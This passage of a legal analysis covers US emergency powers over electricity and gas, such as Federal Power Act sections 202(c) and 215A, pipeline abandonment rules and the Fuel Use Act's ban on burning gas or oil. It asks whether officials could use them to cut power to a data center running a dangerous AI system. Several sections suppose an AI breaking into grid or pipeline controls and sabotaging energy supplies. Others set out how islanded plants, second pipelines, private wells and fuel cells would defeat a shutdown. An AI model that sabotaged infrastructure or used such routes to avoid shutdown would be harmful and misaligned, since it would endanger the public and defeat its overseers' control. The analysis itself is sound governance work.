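There is no publicly known section 303 order against a data center's turbines, or request for one. On April 15, 2026, Senator Sheldon Whitehouse complained to the EPA that it had taken no action over xAI's unpermitted turbines in Southaven. In his letter, published by the Senate Environment and Public Works Committee (2026), he asked whether the agency would enforce permit requirements and seek penalties, but he did not mention section 303. The Southern Environmental Law Center's *NAACP asks court for emergency action to stop illegal air pollution* (2026) describes a request for a preliminary injunction, not an EPA order.

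Private groups cannot use section 303 themselves. Federal waste law lets them sue over an imminent and substantial endangerment, but the Clean Air Act has no equivalent. They also cannot force the EPA to use section 303, because the word "may" in the section leaves that decision to the agency.

The EPA has made such orders harder for its own staff to issue. In *Implementing National Enforcement and Compliance Initiatives Consistently with Executive Orders* (Hall, 2025), a March 2025 memorandum, the agency's acting enforcement chief told staff not to shut down power generation unless there was an imminent and substantial threat to human health or a statute or regulation expressly required it. This test is narrower than Section 303, which also covers threats to public welfare and the environment. Any shutdown also needed advance approval from the head of enforcement or a delegate. These instructions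 are not legally binding and give companies no rights, so a data center could not overturn an order just because EPA staff had ignored them.

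## Federal emergency powers over electricity

The federal government's emergency powers over electricity exist mainly to keep power flowing. Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the Energy Secretary order a private plant to run, but probably not to stop. The secretary can issue such an order within hours and without a hearing. A newer provision, section 215A, might allow a shutdown order, but only in an emergency such as an attack on the grid or a severe solar storm, and it does not cover most islanded plants, which operate separately from the grid.

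### What section 202(c) allows

Congress wrote section 202(c) in 1935 in response to power shortages during the First World War. War factories had exhausted the local supply in Pittsburgh and around Niagara Falls while power plants elsewhere sat idle, because few lines connected utilities. *The President and the Power Grid* (Klass and Owen, 2026) quotes a Senate committee that called the section "a temporary power designed to avoid a repetition" of those conditions.

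As printed in the U.S. Code, the section applies during "any war in which the United States is engaged", with no explicit requirement that Congress have declared it. In peacetime the secretary must first determine that an emergency exists because of a sudden rise in demand for electricity; a shortage of electricity, of facilities to generate or transmit it, or of fuel or water for power plants; or "other causes".

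The secretary may then order temporary connections between facilities and "such generation, delivery, interchange, or transmission of electric energy" as will best meet the emergency and serve the public interest. The secretary can act on request or unprompted, "with or without notice, hearing, or report". If the companies involved cannot agree on a price, the government can set one afterward.

Under rules Congress added in 2015, an order that may conflict with an environmental law can require generation only during the hours necessary to meet the emergency, and it expires after at most 90 days. The secretary can renew it any number of times, for up to 90 days each, after consulting the federal agency responsible for the environmental issue. Other orders have no fixed time limit.

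In return, a company does not violate an environmental law by doing what is necessary to comply with the order. Regulators cannot penalize the company for those actions, and private groups cannot bring a citizen suit over them. If a court later cancels the order, the company keeps this protection for what it has already done.

### The Campbell coal plant

On May 23, 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright ordered the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan to keep running. Its owner, Consumers Energy, had planned to close the 63-year-old plant the following week, with the approval of state regulators and the regional grid operator. The company had to rehire workers and buy coal at inflated prices. According to Klass and Owen, the Energy Department had never before issued a section 202(c) order without a request from a utility, a state or a grid operator.

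The Department of Energy's *Order Addressing Arguments Raised on Rehearing* (2025) records that Energy Secretary Chris Wright determined that parts of the Midwest faced an emergency because of shortages of electricity and generating plants, among other causes. The department later issued similar orders for coal plants in Washington, Indiana and Colorado, according to Jones Day's *DOE Orders on Availability of Coal-Fired Power Plants Challenged in Court* (2026).

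Klass and Owen argue that these orders resemble the wartime ones only superficially. The Federal Power Commission, which held this authority before the Energy Department existed, used section 202(c) 22 times during the Second World War as it built a connected grid, and the emergency measures ended with the war. The recent orders instead keep old plants open that the responsible authorities had agreed to close, at a heavy cost to customers. Congress made states, utilities, grid operators and FERC responsible for keeping enough generation available over the long term, not the Energy Department.

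The evidence of an emergency also weakened over time. The corporation that writes the grid's reliability standards had rated the region's summer risk as "elevated" when the first order came out, but lowered it to "normal" for summer 2026. The Regulatory Review's *The Energy Department Is Trying to Rewrite the Federal Power Act* (2026) points out that the corporation lowered the rating without counting the plants that the orders kept open.

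The department argued in court that the Act gives the secretary broad emergency authority to prevent plants from closing, according to *Coal Plant Order Was Right Call, Energy Dept. Tells DC Circ* (Goldberg, 2026). The Act's text gives this argument some support, because a shortage of generating facilities can exist well before a blackout. An emergency power that the secretary could use only after a blackout had begun would also be of little use.

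The department's own rules give it less support. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Emergency Interconnection of Electric Facilities and the Transfer of Electricity* (1981) defines an emergency as an "unexpected inadequate supply of electric energy". Poor long-term planning can cause an emergency, but the affected utility is then expected to make firm arrangements "so that a continuing emergency order is not needed".

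On September 11, 2026, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, ruled against the department in *People of the State of Michigan v. United States Department of Energy* (2026). The court held that section 202(c) requires "a risk of substantial harm from inadequate electricity supply". The risk must also call for immediate action by the department itself because the states cannot or will not deal with it. The court therefore accepted that the secretary may act before a shortage begins, but not that he may override a state's long-term plans.

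The court vacated the Department of Energy's emergency order delaying the retirement of a Michigan coal plant (Howland, 2026, *Court rejects DOE ‘emergency’ order delaying coal plant retirement as overstep*). The decision was unanimous and was the first defeat for the coal orders, according to *Court Rules Against Trump Order to Keep Costly Michigan Coal Plant Running* (Gearino, Gopal and Lavelle, 2026).

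Even so, the plant is still open. In late October the department asked the full court to rehear the case, according to Cedar News' *Energy Department Asks Full Court to Rehear Michigan Coal Case* (2026). Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Revisit DOE Coal Plant Order Ruling* reports that a group of states led by West Virginia supported the request. A judgment does not normally take effect while such a request is pending. On November 13 the department issued its seventh order for the plant, and environmental groups said they were "evaluating all legal options".

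*Over court objections, DOE issues 7th order to keep Michigan coal plant* (Walton, 2026) reports that Consumers Energy says it has spent more than $300 million keeping the Michigan coal plant open. Canary Media reported that the company's lawyer put the net cost at $43 million at a hearing in May, and that opponents of the order estimated much more.

The first order ran for 90 days, and the court ruled on it almost 16 months after it was issued. An owner who challenges a section 202(c) order will therefore probably have to obey it for most of the lawsuit, unless a court suspends it early.

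### Whether the secretary can order a generator to stop

Everything section 202(c) lists either adds to the supply of electricity or moves it to where people need it. The D.C. Circuit described the section as a power "to briefly compel generation or interconnection" and said that states decide "which generation resources must be built, expanded, reduced, or shut down". These remarks do not settle whether the secretary could close a plant, because nobody had asked the court that question, but they would make it hard for the department to win on that point.

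The wartime commission seems to have read the section the same way. In June 1941 it declared an emergency in the Southeast, where defense factories needed more power, and issued ten section 202(c) orders in a day, including commands to build new connections between companies. But when it wanted people to use less electricity, it issued a "Recommendation for Curtailment". It may simply have preferred persuasion, but the contrast suggests that it doubted its power to order cuts.

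The best argument that the secretary can order a plant to stop relies on the word "such". The secretary may require "such generation" as will best meet the emergency, and in some emergencies the right amount might be zero. The 2015 amendments also protect a company for an "omission" that an order makes necessary, so Congress expected some orders to keep companies from doing something. But the omission could just be a failure to use a pollution control, and it would be odd to read a power to require generation as a power to ban it.

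A court would also ask how closing the plant would relieve a shortage. The government might have an answer if a faulty generator was disturbing the grid and threatening to cause a blackout, but the grid operator could already disconnect that generator.

An AI system that was dangerous for some other reason would not create a shortage of electricity. After the Campbell ruling, the phrase "other causes" probably widens only the list of things that can cause a shortage and so would not cover such a system.

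An order to deliver power to the grid might cut off a data center's computers without stopping its turbines. Suppose a grid-connected data center uses 300 megawatts and its turbines can produce 360. During a shortage, the secretary of energy could order the operator to deliver all 360 megawatts to the grid. The operator would then have to shut down the computers or find another supply, because drawing 300 megawatts back from the grid would defeat the purpose of the order.

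That is the most plausible way to use section 202(c) against a data center's computers, but it would require a real shortage. Earlier delivery orders were also milder. During California's electricity crisis in December 2000, for example, the department's order covered only the power that generators had left after serving their own firm customers. The department's rules also require anyone requesting an order to show that it would not unreasonably impair an affected company's service to its customers.

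### Whether the section covers an islanded plant

Section 202(c) probably covers islanded plants, but mainly so that the Secretary of Energy can order them connected to the grid. The Federal Power Act leaves the regulation of power plants to the states except where it specifically provides otherwise, and Section 202(c) explicitly mentions generation. The Energy Department's rules apply the section to any "entity" that owns or operates a generator. However, they describe a private entity as a "corporation (utility)", so they may not cover a computing company that owns turbines.

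The lack of a grid connection can hardly be a complete defense, because Congress was trying to solve the problem of isolated power systems. One of the 1941 orders required a 100,000-volt line between Duke Power and the Carolina Aluminum Company, which powered a smelter from its own dams. The aluminum company's situation was fairly similar to that of a data center that generates its own electricity.

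An owner could argue that Congress did not mean to force companies outside federal jurisdiction to connect to the grid. Section 202(d) lets such companies connect during an emergency without becoming subject to regulation, and it treats the connection as the company's own choice. The D.C. Circuit did not need to consider this argument because the Campbell plant was already on the grid.

Even if the secretary had authority over a data center's plant, an order to connect it to the grid would often come too late to help, because a new high-voltage line can take months or years to build and a heat wave lasts days. Such an order might make sense in a long war, or where the data center stood next to a substation.

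### The 2026 orders on backup power

In January 2026, during a winter storm, the Department of Energy began authorizing grid operators to have data centers run their backup generators. It issued orders to PJM, ERCOT and two Duke Energy utilities in the Carolinas, according to Utility Dive. It issued another such order to PJM in May because hot weather had arrived while more than 40 gigawatts of power plants were due to be offline for maintenance. Gibson Dunn's *DOE’s Emergency Order Signals New Role for Data Centers’ Backup Power* (2026) notes that the May order was in effect for only three days.

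The June 30 order, for example, was addressed to PJM and ran through July 3, according to The Energy Mag's *DOE Lets PJM Tap AI Data Center Backup Power During Heat Wave*. PJM could use it only as a last resort before or during a Level 3 emergency, the stage at which utilities may have to impose blackouts.

PJM had proposed to cover customers with a peak demand of at least 50 megawatts at their grid connection. The order included standby generators, directly connected generators and batteries. If PJM directed any of them to run, it had to give the department a list within one day.

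The order exempted backup generators that serve critical needs, such as defense, hospitals, 911 call centers, air traffic control, water treatment and gas pipelines. An AI data center would not ordinarily qualify, although the operator of one that did important military work might argue that it served defense.

PJM told the department that it might ask utilities to help by disconnecting customers from grid power "where lawful". This wording suggests that a utility would still need its own right to disconnect a customer, under its tariff or the rules for load shedding.

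Between May and July, the department issued six of these authorizations to PJM and to Southwest Power Pool, which runs the grid from Montana to Louisiana. Some extended earlier ones. As of July, neither operator had used the authority, according to Hoplamazian's *Power grids can't handle AI boom as summer heat triggers emergency orders*. PJM came closest early that month, when demand reached a record and PJM warned data centers and other large users to be ready to switch to backup power within 15 minutes.

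Under these orders, a data center starts its own generators rather than shutting them down, and comes off the grid. Its computers keep running unless the generators fail or run out of fuel. Ari Peskoe, who directs Harvard's Electricity Law Initiative, told Hoplamazian that the orders were "probably a win-win", since data centers would bear some cost but the public would avoid outages. An islanded data center already takes no power from the grid, so the orders do not affect it.

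Moving many data centers off the grid at once can disrupt the grid. That summer, a group of them in northern Virginia abruptly switched to backup power, which removed about 3 percent of electric demand and changed the grid's frequency. Reuters reported voltage disturbances as far away as Chicago. Officials who wanted to disconnect many large sites in an emergency would probably have to do it in stages.

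### Reopening a plant that someone else has closed

The secretary can also use section 202(c) to undo a shutdown under another law. Under the department's rules, an emergency can result from "a regulatory action which prohibits the use of certain electric power supply facilities". In August 2005, the power company Mirant closed its coal plant in Alexandria, Virginia, after state regulators demanded that it deal with the plant's air pollution. The plant helped to supply central Washington, D.C., and in December the department ordered Mirant to run it again whenever the city needed its power.

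The same could happen to a data center with both turbines and a grid connection. If a court shut down the turbines for lack of an air permit, the data center might try to draw hundreds of megawatts from the grid instead. The secretary could cite the resulting risk of a shortage and order the turbines back on. While they ran under that order, the 2015 amendments would protect the owner from a citizen suit over pollution that the order made unavoidable.

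Since the Campbell ruling, the department would have to show that the shortage was a serious and immediate risk that the state could not or would not handle. Opponents could reply that the utility should refuse to serve the extra load.

The owner of an islanded plant is much less likely to get an emergency order keeping it running, because closing the plant does not reduce anyone else's electricity supply. The war clause does not require the secretary to find a shortage first, so it might help if the military depended on the data center. But even a wartime order must "best meet the emergency", and a court might read that phrase as requiring an electricity emergency.

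### Section 215A and attacks on the grid

Congress added section 215A to the Federal Power Act in 2015. It takes effect when the president identifies a "grid security emergency" in writing. Such an emergency is a current or imminent cyberattack, electromagnetic pulse, solar storm or physical attack that seriously harms the reliability of protected electric infrastructure. By early 2025 no president had identified one.

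The Energy Secretary can then order, without notice or a hearing, whatever "emergency measures" are necessary to protect or restore that infrastructure. An order lasts at most 15 days. The secretary can reissue it for up to 15 days at a time, but only if the president confirms in writing each time that the emergency continues or the measure is still needed. A company that breaks an environmental rule to comply with an order gets the same protection as under section 202(c), according to the U.S. Code.

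"Emergency measures" is a much broader phrase than the list in section 202(c). It could easily include shutting down a generator, such as one whose controls a hacker had taken over. But the secretary may order only the bodies that set and enforce reliability standards, and the owners, operators and users of two kinds of infrastructure, to take these measures.

"Critical electric infrastructure" is any part of the bulk power system whose loss would harm national security, economic security, or public health or safety. The bulk power system consists of the facilities needed to run an interconnected transmission network and the electricity from generators that keep that network reliable. An islanded plant is not one of those facilities, and its electricity does not help keep the network reliable.

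"Defense critical electric infrastructure" is any electric infrastructure in the 48 contiguous states or the District of Columbia that serves a facility the secretary has designated as critical to national defense and vulnerable to losing power from an outside provider. It does not have to be part of the bulk power system. The definition excludes infrastructure whose owner or operator also owns or operates the facility.

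The two definitions apply to on-site plants as follows:

| On-site plant | Critical electric infrastructure | Defense critical electric infrastructure |
|---|---|---|
| Grid-connected and needed for the grid's reliability | Probably | Only if another company owns and operates it and it serves a designated facility |
| Islanded, same owner as the data center | No | No |
| Islanded, separate owner and operator, data center not designated | No | No |
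| Islanded, separate owner and operator, data center designated | No | Yes |

Ownership could therefore decide whether section 215A covers an islanded plant. If the secretary designated a data center that bought its power from a separate company next door, section 215A would cover the plant, but not if the data center's owner later bought it. Coverage is less certain when a subsidiary owns the plant. An xAI subsidiary owns the turbines at Southaven that power Colossus 2, and a court might or might not treat xAI and the subsidiary as one owner.

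Section 215A comes closer than section 202(c) to allowing a shutdown in response to an AI system's actions. If an AI system in a grid-connected data center were breaking into the control networks of electric utilities, the president could identify a grid security emergency. The secretary might then order the data center, as a user of the grid, to turn off its computers and the turbines that powered them.

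The company could object that the statute requires a "malicious act" and that software has no malice. That objection looks weak if a person directed the attack, but stronger if nobody did. The company could also argue that the secretary has no power over private turbines that the grid does not need. This argument is weaker, because the secretary may order whatever is necessary to protect the grid, and turning off only the grid supply would let the attack continue on power from the turbines.

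An attack on the grid over the internet could come as easily from an islanded data center as from a connected one, but the islanded data center's owner might not be a "user" of the bulk power system. The government could argue that a company such as Amazon uses the grid at many other sites, so the secretary may give it orders about all of its sites, and the definition does not clearly rule this out. A company whose only data center was islanded would have a much better case for being exempt.

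The section would not apply to an AI system that threatened people without endangering electric infrastructure. The president would have to look to other statutes, such as the Defense Production Act.

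## Cutting off the gas supply

A pipeline company can stop most data centers' on-site turbines by closing a valve, without the owner's cooperation. But an interstate pipeline has a legal duty to keep serving its customers, and officials can generally override that duty only when gas is scarce or a pipe is dangerous. No federal gas law lets an official cut off a data center because of what its computers are doing.

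A little-known 1978 law goes further and lets the president forbid a plant from burning any gas or oil. The president can use this power only during a national energy shortage, and no president is known to have done so.

### From the well to the turbine

Gas leaves a well through small gathering lines, which usually carry it to a processing plant that removes water and impurities. It then enters a large transmission pipeline. A data center connects to that pipeline through a branch line called a lateral, or to a local gas utility's network. At the site, the gas passes through a meter and equipment that adjusts its pressure for the turbines.

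One agency usually regulates the service at each link, and another may regulate its safety:

| Link | Service and rates | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Wells and gathering lines | State oil and gas agency | State agency, with federal rules for some gathering lines |
| Interstate pipeline | FERC | PHMSA |
| Intrastate pipeline | State commission | Usually the state |
| Local gas utility | State commission | Usually the state |
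| Pipes beyond the customer's meter | None | Mostly fire, building and workplace rules |

The Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA), part of the US Transportation Department, writes the national pipeline safety rules. States with a federal certification enforce them on lines inside their borders, under the chapter printed in the U.S. Code's *Pipelines* (2011).

An islanded data center may be outside FERC's authority over electricity but still depend on a gas pipeline that FERC regulates. A developer can avoid that too by using a pipeline that stays within one state. In Texas, the Railroad Commission, the state's oil and gas regulator, oversees such pipelines.

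Large on-site plants burn so much gas that a pipeline is hard to replace. A fairly efficient plant burns about 9,000 British thermal units (Btu) of gas for each kilowatt-hour it generates, so a 1-gigawatt plant running at full output burns 216 billion Btu a day. At about 1,037 Btu per cubic foot, that is about 208 million cubic feet of gas, which is as much as more than a million American homes together use on an average day. Amazon's GW Ranch would need about 1.6 billion cubic feet a day at its full 7.65 gigawatts.

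### Closing the valve

The pipeline company normally controls the valve where a lateral leaves its main line. The company may be able to close the valve remotely from its control room, but otherwise a technician has to drive to the valve.

The turbines would keep running for a short time on the gas left in the lateral. A pipe 24 inches wide and ten miles long holds about 12 million cubic feet of gas at 900 pounds per square inch. If the turbines could use half of that before the pressure fell too low, a 1-gigawatt plant would run for about 40 minutes.

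Ordering the pipeline company to stop delivering gas avoids some of the problems with ordering the data center to shut down. Officials don't need to enter the site or work out which company owns the turbines and which owns the computers. The pipeline company loses some revenue by obeying, but it depends on regulators for the rest of its business and has little reason to defy them for one customer. Its contracts also usually excuse it from delivering gas when a government order prevents delivery.

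Officials still need legal authority to order a company to cut off a data center's gas. A company that did so after only a phone call from a worried official could face a lawsuit.

### Contracts and curtailment

In a shortage, how soon a data center loses its gas depends mainly on its contract with the pipeline company. A firm contract reserves space in the pipe every day, and the company can cut deliveries only for reasons its tariff allows, such as a breakdown or urgent repairs. An interruptible contract is cheaper, but the company can stop deliveries whenever firm customers need the space. A developer whose computers must run around the clock will usually want a firm contract.

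When interstate pipelines ran short of gas in the 1970s, FERC's predecessor, the Federal Power Commission, told them to ration it by use, serving households and small businesses first and large boilers on interruptible contracts last. In *Federal Power Commission v. Louisiana Power & Light* (1972), the Supreme Court held that the commission's authority to ration gas covered sales made directly by a pipeline to the company that burned it. The customer in that case was a utility that burned the gas in its own power plants, so the ruling would readily apply to a data center with turbines.

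Congress gave farms and certain essential industrial processes extra protection in 1978. Turbine fuel for computers does not obviously fit either category.

Interstate pipelines today mostly carry gas that other companies own, so they ration pipeline capacity, not the gas itself. They typically stop interruptible service first, then reduce firm deliveries in proportion to each customer's contract. If a pipeline had already stopped all interruptible service and then lost 30 percent of its capacity, a data center with firm rights to 208 million cubic feet a day would get about 146 million, enough to run a 1-gigawatt plant at 70 percent of capacity.

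States can set the order in which customers get gas from the pipelines they regulate. During the freeze of February 2021, the Railroad Commission of Texas put homes, hospitals and other "human needs" customers first, and power plants that served those customers second. An islanded plant that powers only a data center serves no homes or hospitals, so under a similar ranking it would lose its gas before an ordinary power plant.

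A regulator could not use these rules to single out a data center for reasons unrelated to gas. The Natural Gas Act forbids interstate pipelines from putting any customer at an undue disadvantage. FERC can change a pipeline's tariff, but normally only after holding a hearing and finding that the existing terms are unjust or discriminatory.

### Why a pipeline cannot simply drop a customer

An interstate pipeline company that feared an AI system would need FERC's approval to stop serving the data center that ran it. Section 7(b) of the Natural Gas Act, reprinted in the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Compilation of Selected Energy-Related Legislation*, requires this approval before a pipeline abandons any service. FERC must first hold a hearing and find either that too little gas remains to justify the service or that the "public convenience or necessity" permits its end.

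The Supreme Court read this duty strictly in *United Gas Pipe Line v. McCombs* (1979). Gas producers had stopped deliveries from a tract in Texas when its known reserves ran out, and later found more gas deeper down. The Court held that they still owed the new gas to the original pipeline because the commission had never approved an abandonment.

FERC would probably reject a request to abandon gas service to a data center because of the computing done there, since "public convenience" probably does not cover every kind of public safety. In *NAACP v. Federal Power Commission* (1976), the Supreme Court held that similar words in the Act did not give the commission a general license to promote public welfare. The words take their meaning from the Act's purpose, which is mainly to secure plentiful gas at reasonable prices.

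The duty does not guarantee gas at all times. A pipeline that rations space under its tariff, or closes a line to repair it or obey a safety order, has not abandoned the service. FERC has also given pipelines advance approval to end most transportation service when the contract expires. But a customer with a long-term firm contract at the maximum rate can usually keep its space by matching the best rival offer. A pipeline company that wanted to stop serving a data center might therefore wait 15 or 20 years for the contract to end and still have to continue.

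Section 7(b) does not protect a data center on a purely intrastate pipeline, where the contract and state law determine whether the pipeline company can end service. It also no longer binds most producers and traders that sell the gas. A trader could refuse to sell to a data center once their contract allowed it, but the data center could then buy gas from someone else and use the same pipeline.

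### The president's gas-emergency powers

Sections 301 to 303 of the Natural Gas Policy Act of 1978 let the president move gas to the people who need it most after declaring a natural gas supply emergency. Under the U.S. Code, a severe shortage that endangers supplies for "high-priority uses" must exist or be imminent, nationally or in one region. The president must also have exhausted alternatives as far as practicable. The declaration lasts up to 120 days, and the president can extend it repeatedly.

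According to PolicyRisk, high-priority uses are homes, businesses that use less than 50,000 cubic feet on a peak day, and any use where a cut would endanger life, health or property. A 1-gigawatt plant uses more than 4,000 times the limit for businesses. Its owner could argue that it falls in the last category because a sudden loss of power would damage the servers, or because hospitals relied on them. The first argument would be weak if the operator had enough warning to shut the servers down properly.

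In an emergency, section 302 lets the government authorize pipelines and local utilities to buy extra gas on special terms, under contracts of up to four months. The government can also order other pipelines to carry that gas, within their available capacity. Section 303 lets it allocate gas that someone else already owns. If the parties can't agree on a price, the president sets the compensation after a hearing. A separate provision covers gas that the user owns, which matters because a large data center may buy its gas near the well and pay a pipeline only to carry it.

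The Energy Secretary can exercise these powers, but only the president can declare, extend or end the emergency. Federal orders override any conflicting state or local program for allocating gas, according to the U.S. Code.

Congress modeled the law on its response to a gas shortage the year before. The winter of 1976–77 was unusually cold, and interstate pipelines had too little gas, partly because federal price controls made it more profitable to sell gas within the states that produced it. Pipelines cut deliveries to industrial customers, and factories and schools closed. On February 2, 1977, President Jimmy Carter signed the Emergency Natural Gas Act and declared an emergency under it. The chairman of the Federal Power Commission, who administered the act, directed gas from better-supplied pipelines to those in the East that could not supply enough for homes.

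The 1977 program is a good precedent for taking gas from one group of customers and giving it to another, but a poor one for choosing a customer to shut down. Officials moved gas between pipeline companies, and most of the factories that closed had lost their gas through ordinary curtailment. No declaration is known to have been made under the 1978 version of the law.

These powers could shut down a data center in a real shortage, but an order would last only as long as the emergency. A president who wanted to redirect gas for some other reason would need a different law, perhaps the Defense Production Act, and a governor might use a state energy-emergency statute.

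Another 1978 law lets the president ban some plants from burning gas during a similar emergency. The plant must have been able to burn oil without damage at some time since September 1, 1977, and oil must be available to it for as long as the order lasts. The ban must also free significant amounts of gas for high-priority uses. Justia's *Emergency conversion of utilities and other facilities* (2022) gives the full conditions.

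That law is almost useless for shutting down computers because it covers only plants that can switch fuels. A data center with turbines that can burn either gas or diesel would switch to diesel and keep running, and one with gas-only turbines would be exempt. The law does protect an order issued under it unusually well in court. Before a final judgment, only the federal district court in Washington can suspend the order, and only after giving the parties an opportunity for a hearing.

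### Closing an unsafe pipeline

PHMSA can close a pipeline quickly, even when there is no shortage. Under section 60112 of the federal pipeline-safety law, the Transportation Secretary must order corrective action after finding that a pipeline "is or would be hazardous to life, property, or the environment". The action can include suspending or restricting use of the pipeline. The full text appears in PolicyRisk's *Pipeline Facilities Hazardous to Life and Property*.

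The agency normally gives the pipeline operator notice and a chance at a hearing first. It can skip both if delay would probably cause serious harm, but must then offer a hearing as soon as practicable. The agency can act even if the operator has broken no rule, as it explained when it published its procedures in the Federal Register. The statute sets no time limit, so the line can stay closed until the operator fixes the problem.

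These orders usually follow an accident. Explorer Pipeline, which carries gasoline and other fuels, had a line fail on July 14, 2007, and PHMSA issued an order within days. The order took effect as soon as the company received it, according to PHMSA's *Corrective Action Order* (2007).

In a more recent case, a natural gas pipeline owned by El Paso Natural Gas ruptured near Coolidge, Arizona, on August 15, 2021, killing two people. The company isolated the broken section, and PHMSA then issued a corrective action order that barred it from restarting the line without the agency's approval. The line did not return to service until February 2023, about 18 months later. The closure reduced the gas available to buyers farther west, but El Paso kept serving customers through other lines along the route. A data center on a system like that might have lost little or no gas.

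The law also provides for two related kinds of order, according to CustomsMobile. A safety order deals with slower risks, such as corrosion, and normally requires notice first. An emergency order, which Congress added in 2016, addresses an imminent hazard and can restrict many pipeline companies at once without prior notice. PHMSA must consider how the restrictions would affect service to customers. If a company challenges the order, the agency generally has 30 days to decide. If it misses that deadline, the order lapses unless the agency finds that the hazard continues.

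A dangerous data center at the end of a pipeline would probably not make the pipeline itself hazardous under the law. The Transportation Secretary must consider factors including the age of the pipe, the material inside it, the soil and the number of people nearby. The list ends with "other factors the Secretary considers appropriate", but a court would probably read those words as covering only other features of the pipeline and its surroundings.

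PHMSA would have a much better case if an AI system had broken into a pipeline's controls and could raise the pressure to a dangerous level. The agency could then order the operator to shut down the pipeline. The order would protect people living nearby, but it would stop the AI system only if the same pipeline supplied the data center running it.

### The emergency ban on burning gas or oil

Section 404 of the *Powerplant and Industrial Fuel Use Act of 1978* gives the president a more direct power. After declaring a "severe energy supply interruption", the president may forbid any electric power plant or "major fuel-burning installation" to use natural gas, petroleum or both as a primary energy source. Because the order applies to the plant rather than the pipeline, it covers fuel already on site, and it could stop the turbines and the diesel generators together.

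Congress passed the Act to save oil and gas by making large users burn coal. In 1987, after the shortages had ended, Congress repealed the Act's general ban on using those fuels in new power plants but kept the emergency power in section 404. Counsel Stack's *Emergency authorities* still lists that section as current law in 2026.

The Act also covers plants that sell no electricity. It defines an electric power plant as a boiler, gas turbine or combined-cycle unit that produces power for sale or exchange. A turbine that supplies only its owner's computers falls outside that definition but counts as a major fuel-burning installation, a category that requires no sale and also includes internal combustion engines.

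Generating units at data centers are also rarely too small to qualify. A single unit qualifies if it can burn at least 100 million Btu of fuel an hour, which would generate about 11 megawatts at 9,000 Btu per kilowatt-hour. Smaller units at one site qualify if together they can burn at least 250 million Btu an hour, enough for about 28 megawatts. The Energy Secretary can, by rule, exclude units below 100 million Btu an hour from that total, which might help a campus that relied entirely on small engines.

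The coverage depends more on the equipment than on who owns it:

| On-site equipment above the size limits | If it sells its power | If it powers only its owner's computers |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed gas turbines | Covered as a power plant | Covered as a fuel-burning installation |
| Fixed gas or diesel engines | Covered as a fuel-burning installation | Covered as a fuel-burning installation |
| Trailer-mounted turbines | Covered only if "stationary" | Covered only if "stationary" |
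| Fuel cells | Not covered | Not covered |

The Act does not define "stationary", so the owner of trailer-mounted turbines could argue, as xAI did about its turbines in Southaven, that they are not stationary. A ban under the Act would not cover fuel cells, because they are not boilers, turbines or engines. The fuel cells planned for Oracle's Project Jupiter could keep running during a ban that shut down a turbine plant of the same size.

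The 1987 amendments left another possible loophole. They removed major fuel-burning installations from the Act's definition of "primary energy source", as Counsel Stack records, so the definition now mentions only power plants. A data center could argue that its turbines therefore have no primary energy source for the president to ban. A court would probably reject this argument, because Section 404 still names fuel-burning installations and those words would become meaningless. The more natural reading is that "primary energy source" has its ordinary meaning when applied to those installations.

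An owner might also object that Congress wanted plants to change fuels, not close. The Department of Energy's *Federal Emergency Authorities* (2015) describes section 404 as a power to order "a switch to a fuel other than natural gas or petroleum". A gas turbine cannot burn coal, so most data centers would have to shut down under such an order. But section 404 does not require that a plant be able to switch. The separate law on plants that can burn oil does require this, and both laws date from November 9, 1978, so Congress evidently knew how to limit a ban to plants with an alternative.

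The requirement of a severe energy supply interruption is much harder to avoid. The U.S. Code defines it as a national energy shortage that the president determines is a lasting emergency and may do major harm to national safety or the economy. The shortage must result, or be likely to result, from an interruption in petroleum supplies or from sabotage, terrorism or an act of God. A regional gas shortage would not be enough, and neither would a national one that arose only because data centers and other customers wanted more gas than producers could supply.

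An AI system could cause such an interruption by sabotaging pipelines or refineries across the country. The president could then ban the data center running that system from burning gas or oil, because section 404 lets the order apply to "any" plant. The section does not expressly require the president to treat similar plants alike or to show how much fuel each ban would save. The definition would not cover an AI system that was dangerous but left energy supplies intact.

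The president must make the decision personally and cannot delegate it to the Energy Secretary. The order must appear in the Federal Register, and the president must report it to Congress within five days of issuing it. The president does not have to hold a hearing first. The owner would have fewer grounds to sue than if an agency had issued the order. In *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992), the Supreme Court held that the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts strike down arbitrary agency decisions, does not cover the president. A court could probably still decide whether the order exceeded the statute.

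An order ends after 90 days, or when the interruption ends, if that is sooner. The president can extend it with another order, but must send that order to Congress under a procedure that lets either house block it within 15 days. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court held that one house of Congress cannot veto executive action alone, so the president might ignore a vote against the extension. The owner might then argue that Congress would not have allowed extensions without the veto, so the power to extend an order is invalid too.

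No published section 404 order is known, although presidents have often responded to oil emergencies. *Energy Security* (2026), by the congressional audit office GAO, lists emergency sales from the national oil reserve in 1991, 2005, 2011 and 2022, and describes another release that began in March 2026 because of the war in Iran. In 2005, President George W. Bush found that "a severe energy supply interruption exists" (White House, 2005), but he did so under the law on the oil reserve, which has its own test and takes account of price increases, whereas section 404 requires a shortage. GAO notes that the United States has become less vulnerable to physical oil shortages but is still exposed to high world prices, so an oil crisis today is less likely to meet section 404's test.

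### Stored fuel, second pipelines and private wells

A data center can prepare for the loss of its pipeline by storing fuel. Diesel tanks commonly hold enough for a day or two, but running a large plant for longer is difficult. A 1-gigawatt plant that switched to diesel would burn about 1.6 million gallons a day, or roughly 200 tanker-truck loads. Officials could watch for the trucks, though stopping them would require separate legal authority. Stored liquefied natural gas can last longer, since a large insulated tank can hold the equivalent of 1 billion cubic feet of gas, enough to run the same plant for almost five days.

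A second pipeline is a better safeguard. If two companies serve a site and either can supply all its gas, ordering one to stop has no effect on the computers. This is realistic in Pecos County, Texas, the site of Amazon's GW Ranch, because several large pipelines meet there at the Waha trading hub. Officials who wanted to stop such a plant would have to identify every connection and close them all at about the same time. A safety order would be poorly suited to that because PHMSA would need evidence that each pipeline was hazardous.

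A developer in a gas field could also drill its own wells and pipe the gas straight to its turbines. If the gas never left the state, no interstate pipeline would be involved and FERC would have no authority over the supply. The state's oil and gas agency could still close a well that broke its rules. But a 1-gigawatt plant would need about 42 wells even if each produced 5 million cubic feet a day, and the developer would have to keep drilling because the output of a shale well falls quickly.

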